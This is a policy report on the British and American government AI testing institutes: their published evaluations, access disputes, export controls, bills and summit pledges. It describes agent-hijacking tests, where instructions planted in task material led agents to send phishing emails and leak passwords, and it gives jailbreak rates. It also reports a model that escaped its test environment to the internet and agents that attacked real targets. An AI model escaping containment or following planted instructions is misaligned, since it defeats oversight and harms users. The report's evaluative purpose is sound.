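The letter went further and promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering how companies monitor their most advanced models, how open they are about automated research and how they manage risk. Burnham wants to discuss the drafts with other G20 governments. The 2023 founding paper described a body that would examine models and report what they could do. Ministers later explained its new name mainly in terms of criminals and hostile states. By the end of 2026, the institute was advising companies on how to keep control of the systems that build their next models.

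## What the US center has tested and published since

Between June 2025 and August 2026, the US center published five reports on Chinese AI models and none devoted to an American one. It continued to test American models but published those results only as comparison scores in the reports on Chinese models. In 2024, both of the tests it published were of American models.

### American models

Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It is unclear how many of these concerned American models, or how many the center had finished before Lutnick renamed it. By that May, it had published results for seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and five Chinese models since. Even if each of the seven counts as a separate evaluation, more than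 four in five evaluations remain unpublished.

Edwards added that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without refusals. Members of the TRAINS taskforce can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. The taskforce has grown since 2024, but NIST lists no report by the taskforce itself.

The center's work supports the claim about safeguards. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff compared this Chinese model with three American ones whose "system-level" safeguards they had switched off. These safeguards are filters that a developer places around a model. Staff left on the refusals that developers train into the model itself. The public cannot use the American models in this state. The scores below are therefore the closest thing to a published US government test of the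 leading American models of early 2026.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive: hard puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |
| PortBench: rewriting a software tool in another programming language | 80.1% | 78.0% | 60.7% | 41.7% |

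The ExploitBench score measures progress towards a working attack. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview's score of 57.2% therefore does not mean that it took over the target 57.2% of the time.

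The center has not published any measure of how much an American model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although Lutnick included both dangers in its remit. The only American models it has named as comparisons are from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the public has no US government scores for Google's or xAI's models. The center has also not disclosed what its testers recommended to developers or whether the developers acted on those recommendations.

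Developers could fill some of these gaps, but they have disclosed more about the British tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered, and none from the US center. These documents don't reveal what the US government found. One explanation for the difference, which Transformer thought likely, is that the British testers are better at breaking safeguards. Another is that the center concentrates on what models can do, or passes on its findings in classified form.

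### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center published its first report on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by any government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

The center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 sets of tests, some public and some that the center had built privately with universities and other agencies. Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the center ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore describe the models without any filter that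 DeepSeek adds to its app.

The center measured security in two ways. First, it sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak and counted how often the model answered. Second, it tested for "agent hijacking" by giving the model an ordinary task and software tools, then planting hostile instructions in the material the model had to work with. A hijacked agent follows those instructions instead of doing the user's task. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

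The center measured political content with 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Graders checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. The table combines figures from NIST, Ticong and Daily Security Review.

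| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) solved | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) solved | 55% (V3.1) | 63% to 67% |
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacked into trying to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacked into sending phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | None (leading model) |
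| Misleading party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |
| Misleading party narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |

The security gaps are far too large to be measurement error, and they matter to any company that lets a model read its email. The political gap is smaller than NIST made it sound. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading narratives as American models, but in English, DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in only one answer in 20, about twice the American rate.

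The center also compared the cost of V3.1 with that of GPT-5-mini, a smaller American model of similar ability, and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for the same level of performance. DeepSeek charged less per word, but V3.1 needed more attempts and steps to finish a task.

Lutnick used the results to promote American products. In NIST's announcement, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

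In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a "political hit piece". He builds and releases models without safeguards, so he has a stake in the reputation of open models, but some of his objections are good. He pointed out that nobody had tested American models for American bias. The center could reply that its instructions covered only foreign influence. That explains the omission, but readers still can't tell whether DeepSeek is unusually partisan or just partisan about China.

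He also objected that the center had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, which tend to have weaker safeguards than models that companies keep on their own servers. The center had included one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but a business choosing between models it can download would want to know how DeepSeek compares with the others too.

On national security, Hartford argued that the center blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's online service, which sends data to China, and running its models on one's own computers, which does not. The difference is real, but hijacking is a risk either way. An agent running on a company's own servers can still follow instructions in a stranger's email and send out the company's passwords.

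He was also suspicious of the private tests because outsiders cannot repeat them. That is a real drawback, but developers may train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not, which makes the models look better than they are. The center's later work on DeepSeek suggests that this problem matters in practice.

Hartford's most important point was that the report contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or spying in the models. Lutnick had told the center in June 2025 to look for backdoors, but it has not announced finding one in any of its published reports on Chinese models. The models may still contain one, since a well-made backdoor is very hard to find, but the published case against them is based on their weak safeguards and political slant.

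### Later reports on Chinese models

In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was the most capable from China at its release but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The center expanded its political questions and asked them in four languages. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, as many as the most censored model the center had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so people using the model in those languages might never notice the censorship.

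The next report, published on 1 May 2026, covered only the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Staff find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then put the models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

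GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The method combines all skills into one number, though a model can be further behind in some fields than in others.

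DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The center found the larger gap on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, which is private. The center had committed to its list of tests in advance, so staff could not have chosen the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. This answers part of Hartford's complaint, but outsiders still have to trust that the private tests are fair.

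This time the center found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. Two months later it also reported some good security results for GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. Testers chose the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each scenario, and none succeeded against the model. Staff were evidently still able to publish findings that favoured Chinese models, despite the instruction to promote American AI.

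The rest of the GLM-5.2 report was less favorable. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step without a stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. In that comparison, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. CAISI reasonably chose this setup to match how people would use each model, but the results don't show whose training produced the safer model.

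CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar in overall ability to a model from December 2025 and in hacking to one from February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and estimated a lag of four to seven months, which is close enough to suggest that CAISI did not exaggerate its figures for effect.

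UK AISI and CAISI worked together on the last of the five reports, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for making it publicly downloadable. In their tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never gained full control of the target, which the best models did on about 20 of 41 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

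The testing was useful because it gave companies a warning before the model became impossible to withdraw, along with the caveat that the simulated network had no defenders. The report was the first joint one by the two institutes that NIST lists since their test of o1 in December 2024.

### The reported stop on publication

On 9 June, six weeks before the Kimi K3 report, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center would go on testing internally. The Journal cited unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind the decision. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use models such as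 Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

No other source has independently confirmed this. Transformer stated it as fact in July, but the two sources it quoted on the center's current work were describing its continued testing. Two members of Congress who wrote to the administration about the stop both cited press reports. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

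The center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026), and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later. The pause therefore either lasted less than six weeks or never covered Chinese models.

If it covered only American models, it changed little publicly, because the center had published no separate report on an American model since 2024. The GLM-5.2 report still included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, the American model that had reportedly alarmed the officials. A short pause fits these facts best, though officials may also have banned separate reports on American models.

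Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote one of the letters to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that its reports help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released the letter on 30 June, and the GLM-5.2 report appeared 17 days later. The letter may have helped get the report published, but there is no evidence that it did.

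The other came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) complained that the center had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test for them in future. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for this work. Khanna was right that the results had stopped, since the center included them in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking but in none of the three that followed.

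The June order can't have been the original cause, however, since the center had already left political content out of its V4 Pro report on 1 May. Staff may have dropped it because they had limited time, or because they thought hacking mattered more once Chinese models had become good at it. The Action Plan also told the center to publish such findings only "as appropriate". The security testing continued, but the reports no longer covered political content, the part of the testing most open to accusations of propaganda.

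### Standards and work for other agencies

The center's third line of work is helping people build, test and buy AI systems. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative is meant to promote industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agents' security and identity.

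The center asked companies and researchers for evidence on threats to agents and ways of protecting them, with replies due by 9 March, while another part of NIST consulted on how agents should prove who they are acting for. If an agent asks a bank to move money, for example, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do.

The center has also published guidance for testers. Edwards noted that it had asked for comments on draft best practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST lists two further documents:

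- NIST AI 800-3 is about statistics. It argues that evaluators should choose an explicit model for analysing their results, which affects how confident they can be that one AI system has really beaten another.
- NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to describe how people monitor AI systems after release and what makes it difficult.

Such documents attract less attention than a report on DeepSeek, but they may stay useful longer, because a sound method for calculating a test score's margin of error works on every later model, even though the score itself goes out of date within months.

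In March 2026 the center signed two agreements. One was with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of testing AI systems without exposing confidential data. The other was with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI tools. The center will supply methods for measuring how well the tools work in everyday government use, including how secure and reliable they are (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). It will also help write guidelines for testing tools before agencies adopt them and checking them afterwards.

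This work is mainly about whether a product does its job, and only partly about whether it is dangerous. It could still improve safety, because companies want government contracts and an agency can decline to buy a tool that fails a test. But it adds to the workload of about 30 people.

NIST also tests AI outside the center. In July 2026 another division launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme for testing models on data that developers have not seen (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

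The table compares the center's published work in its first year with what came after the renaming.

| Type of work | 2024 to January 2025 | June 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on American models | Two, both with the UK institute | None |
| Reports on Chinese models | None | Five, one with the UK institute |
| Guidance to developers on managing dangerous abilities | Two drafts of one document | No final version listed |
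| Guidance on testing and monitoring | None listed | Two finished documents and one draft |
| Help for agencies buying AI | None listed | Agreement with the GSA |

The center has published more since the renaming, and most of it is competent technical work. But developers have lost some guidance. In 2024 the center was writing advice on how they should assess and reduce the risks from their own models, and NIST lists only the two drafts of it. Most of the newer guidance covers how to measure a system, but not what a company should do if the results are alarming.

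### Loss of control

The center has not published any tests for loss of control. None of its five reports on Chinese models describes a test of whether a model deceives its operators, resists shutdown or copies itself.

The hijacking tests measure a different danger from loss of control, since a hijacked agent is obeying a human attacker. The closest the center came to testing for loss of control was in 2024, when it measured how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could improve a machine-learning model, a skill that might one day help AI systems develop without human direction. The center may also have tested American models for loss of control in private.

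In August, weeks after the joint report, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet while outside researchers were evaluating it, according to Khanna. One of the researchers called it "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". The center and the UK institute had measured how far the model could get when told to attack a network, but their report did not cover whether it would break out of a test without being told to.

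## Access to models and influence over government decisions

Neither institute has ever had legal power over AI developers. Companies choose whether to share their models, and officials don't have to act on the test results. In 2026 the US center signed agreements with three more companies, but it had little influence over its own government's decision to block two of Anthropic's models. The UK institute had the Prime Minister's attention, but in September it could not test Anthropic's newest model. Unnamed officials said that the White House had asked American companies not to give the UK institute access to new models.

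### The American agreements

On 5 May 2026 the US center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release, and allow testing in classified settings. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk said the changes brought those agreements into line with the Trump administration's priorities.

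NIST wrote that the agreements would help the government understand what AI can do and "the state of international AI competition". That phrase comes from Lutnick's task list of June 2025, so in this case the new remit did affect the terms on which companies supply their models. In 2024 the center had planned to suggest safety improvements to developers. The 2026 announcement has a weaker equivalent, "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not include the terms of the agreements, such as how long before release a company should supply a model, so outsiders can't tell what either side gained or gave up.

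Five companies now had agreements with the center, up from two under Biden. Tom's Hardware reported that every major American frontier developer now took part in voluntary testing, but this overlooks Meta. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* pointed out that Meta had no part in the announcement.

Six days later, the Commerce Department's web notice about the new agreements was gone. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) reports that its address showed an error message on the afternoon of 11 May and later redirected to the center's general website, which did not then include details of the testing arrangement. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House answered her questions.

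The removal does not seem to have ended the agreements. Two sources told Transformer in July that the center was still testing frontier models, and NIST's website carries its own announcement dated 5 May. But the companies had agreed to hand over unreleased products on trust, and within a week the department withdrew its public account of the deal without explanation.

### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

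Until September 2026 the UK institute seemed to have little trouble getting access to models. A minister told the House of Lords in May that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. In another answer on 16 June, also reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister described the institute as one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

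Ministers were less forthcoming about individual companies. In January, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament). The public record of the institute's access before the dispute is therefore incomplete.

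On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and gave it only to approved American organisations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the UK institute had not received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and that its relationships with companies let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

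Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is less certain. A British government source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US administration had requested this, according to a detailed account of the report by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika (*Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons on 9 September, Burnham answered that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

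On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The senior official said that the developers are American and that the White House had treated every new frontier model this way. A British official then confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard.

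These people all spoke anonymously, and neither government publicly confirmed the request. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the story had sources in both governments, and one of them defended the policy instead of denying it, so the White House very probably made the request.

It is harder to establish that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that the company appeared to have followed the request, and LBC later stated as fact that the request had led Anthropic to stop the British review. However, the reports do not date the request, and the model had come out 23 days before Politico's story. A standing policy on every new frontier model would explain the decision, but the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra that same month. The two accounts can be reconciled only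 if American officials had finished reviewing Astra in time for the British to test it, or if the senior official was exaggerating.

ITPro also counted a second refusal by Anthropic, because on 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. No official has confirmed that the UK institute missed any of these models.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)).

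The next day, Narayan said on the record that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. Argon is Google's model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that either company had resumed. He came about as close as any minister did to admitting there had been a problem when he said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models as a result of "the conversations we've had".

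Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days, and no official has confirmed that the institute has since received it. Anthropic and the institute were still working together in late October and published a joint review of the older Mythos 5's supply-chain attack, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

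### Who should test first

The US has a reasonable case for getting access to new models first. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, US agencies want to fix their own systems before anyone else has it. Each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model also increases the risk that it will be stolen.

But a review takes time, and companies release models every few weeks. If American officials finish after the release date, the UK institute can no longer test the model before deployment, and any weakness it finds will already be in a product people are using. That could be a serious loss, given the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute with finding. Press accounts identify the reviewers only as "US authorities", so it is unclear whether the center would have done the reviews.

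In July, according to MLex, the Commons science committee warned that American restrictions on advanced models showed that even allies' decisions could cut the UK off from critical technology. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that by September some in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models. The Trump administration had also declined to publish its AI security framework, so foreign governments could not read the rules that would determine when they got access to a model.

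Narayan drew the same lesson after access returned. He said a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The June 2026 decision to block two Anthropic models is the best test of the US center's influence, because it concerned the dangers Lutnick had told the center to measure.

On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national". The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off every customer. A member of the House of Lords said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90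 minutes to comply.

The Financial Times, as relayed by Minval Politika, reported that officials imposed the restrictions after discovering a jailbreak. By 27 June the government had authorised limited access to Mythos 5 (Deccan Chronicle, *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could release Fable 5 widely, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

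The UK institute had tested both models before release. Transformer reported that the US center seemed to have tested "the model" days before it went offline. Chris Fall, the center's director at the time, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities.

Others advised the White House. Politico's list of the officials in the first discussions, which Transformer reproduced, included these people:

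- Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director
- Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary
- Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls
- three members of the White House staff

Fall was not on the list. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the first response.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer described a "war of influence" among people close to Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick seemed to have less influence than they did. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had "little influence over what actually happened", and it reached the same conclusion about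 the government's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and private advice can matter even if no one reports it. Fall's technical meetings may have helped end the restrictions. Testers also don't normally decide policy, and the UK institute doesn't either. It is worrying, though, that officials apparently acted before they held detailed technical talks.

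On 12 June, an experienced tester could have told the officials that one more jailbreak did not by itself make Anthropic's models more dangerous than competitors' models, because the UK institute had found a jailbreak for every system in its Trends Report. The officials needed to know how hard the jailbreak was to find, what it let a user do, and whether other models would do the same. The center could have answered those questions, and in June 2025 Lutnick had told it to work with the export control office in its own department.

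### Gold Eagle

In July the administration extended its control from blocking models to choosing who could use them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had decided which organisations could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI had a similar scheme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both companies now needed official approval for their lists of partners under a government programme called Gold Eagle. The story came from CNBC, which cited two unnamed people. The White House called participation voluntary, but those sources disagreed.

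Constantin's summary of the programme attributes the decisions to the administration and does not mention the center. That fits Trump's June 2026 order, which gave the NSA the job of deciding which models needed special treatment. The center has no publicly known role in choosing the partners, though it may still supply test results to those who do. It had better prospects of influencing standards. Transformer reported that the White House was working on voluntary standards for AI models and that the center would reportedly play a "crucial" part.

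### The UK institute's place in government

British ministers have used the UK institute's findings more openly. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government cited the institute's test of the model in an open letter to business leaders about cyber threats. Ministers wrote that Mythos was much better at cyberattacks than any model the institute had assessed before, and that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

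The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research programme between the two bodies and DSIT on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Working with the NCSC gives the institute a second way to get its findings to people who can use them, since the NCSC already deals with the companies and public bodies that attackers target.

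The UK institute's link to the Prime Minister grew stronger in 2026. Jade Leung advised Downing Street while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and in November Prime Minister Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter to him about AI systems that improve themselves. According to 10 Downing Street, he announced an AI Cabinet committee that he would chair. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the institute's letter. He also used the institute's warnings to argue for international action.

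Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he could not require either. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in July that the institute was "disconnected from regulatory action", which left a gap between finding risks and preventing them. Transformer, however, wrote that the institute's work feeds into regulation. In the known examples, ministers warned businesses and lobbied other governments, but no regulator acted against a developer because of a test, which favours the Ada Lovelace Institute's view.

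### How much the 2025 changes explain

Both institutes lacked legal powers from the start, so the new names and remits did not cause that weakness. The UK's renaming also had little to do with the dispute over access. The White House reportedly wanted to protect American systems from models that are good at hacking, and it would have had the same concern if the UK institute had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

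The 2025 changes mattered more in the United States than in the UK, but mainly for access to models. The new remit Lutnick gave the center shaped its renegotiated agreements. The White House's hostility to Anthropic and the rivalry among Trump's advisers better explain why officials ignored the center in June 2026 than the remit does, since Lutnick had kept the center as the industry's main contact and connected it to the export control office. Biden's officials never blocked a particular model after its release, so nobody knows whether they would have listened to the center more closely.

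### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties want to establish the center in law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish or ignore it. The table lists the latest reported status of each proposal.

| Proposal | Money for the center | Main changes | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | No sum reported | Puts the center into law; sets up a coalition with allies on standards | Introduced 26 February 2026 |
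| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Puts the center into law; orders a study of moving it out of NIST | Passed committee unanimously, 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | $100 million | Moves the center out of NIST; has it license and oversee outside auditors | Not introduced by July 2026 |

The Senate bill has two Democratic and two Republican sponsors, and a version of it passed committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk. It would also require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological and cyber threats.

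The House bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that limits how much new funding a bill can authorise. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

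As reported, neither bill would require a company to submit a model or an official to read the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the House bill's funding the center could do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The Great American AI Act goes further by requiring frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but the companies could ignore the auditor's recommendations. It would also override many state AI laws, which cost it the support of most Democrats.

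### The missing UK bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by November 2026. When asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a minister in Kyle's department, said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. That approach suits a hiring tool or a medical device better than a frontier model, which may be dangerous before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

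After OpenAI's agents hacked a real company in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can demand models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm.

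Such a law would stop a company from refusing British testers by its own choice. It would be less useful against an order from the White House. If the White House told Anthropic not to share a model and the UK government demanded access, the company could avoid the conflict by not selling the model in Britain, which would leave the UK unable to use or test it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, using the free testing software it already publishes, and to study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They also warn against stretching its technical staff too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder. The institute already funds some research through the £27 million Alignment Project.

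## The summit pledges compared with what the two governments did

Neither government clearly broke a promise it made at Bletchley Park or Seoul, partly because the promises were weak. The UK kept most of them and dropped only one subject, bias. The US still has its testing body, but it has narrowed the range of dangers the body looks for and seems to share less with other countries than it did in 2024.

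### What the governments promised

The pledges are spread over six texts, none of them a treaty. They contain no penalties and no way to check whether a government has done what it endorsed. Their force depends on the verbs the governments chose and on how embarrassing it would be to break the pledges.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the strongest verb of the summit pledges. In it, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. They use looser wording for what they will do together, which is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They also note that their approaches may differ with national circumstances.

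In the declaration, the governments named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks, and said they were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They listed bias, fairness and privacy separately, as matters that need to be addressed, without stating who should address them.

Ten of these countries and the EU met leading developers the next day, without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records what they agreed. It is a chair's statement, meaning the host's summary of a meeting, so it carries less weight than a text the leaders negotiated line by line. But it is also the most specific of the six on testing:

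- Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release.
- They "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in public bodies that can do such tests.
- They plan to share the results, where that is safe and appropriate, with other countries where the model will be deployed.
- The tests should cover national security, public safety and "significant societal harms".

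The phrase "developed within their countries" left most of the testing to the US, because most of the leading developers are American. The UK has a weaker claim to test their models, based on the plan to share results and on a sentence that preserves each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed in its country.

Governments endorsed three more texts at Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU "support" efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes "and/or other relevant institutions", and "strive to promote cooperation" between them. Its annex is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which the same governments express a "shared intent" to take steps towards a common scientific understanding.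 These steps "may include" sharing information about models and creating tests together.

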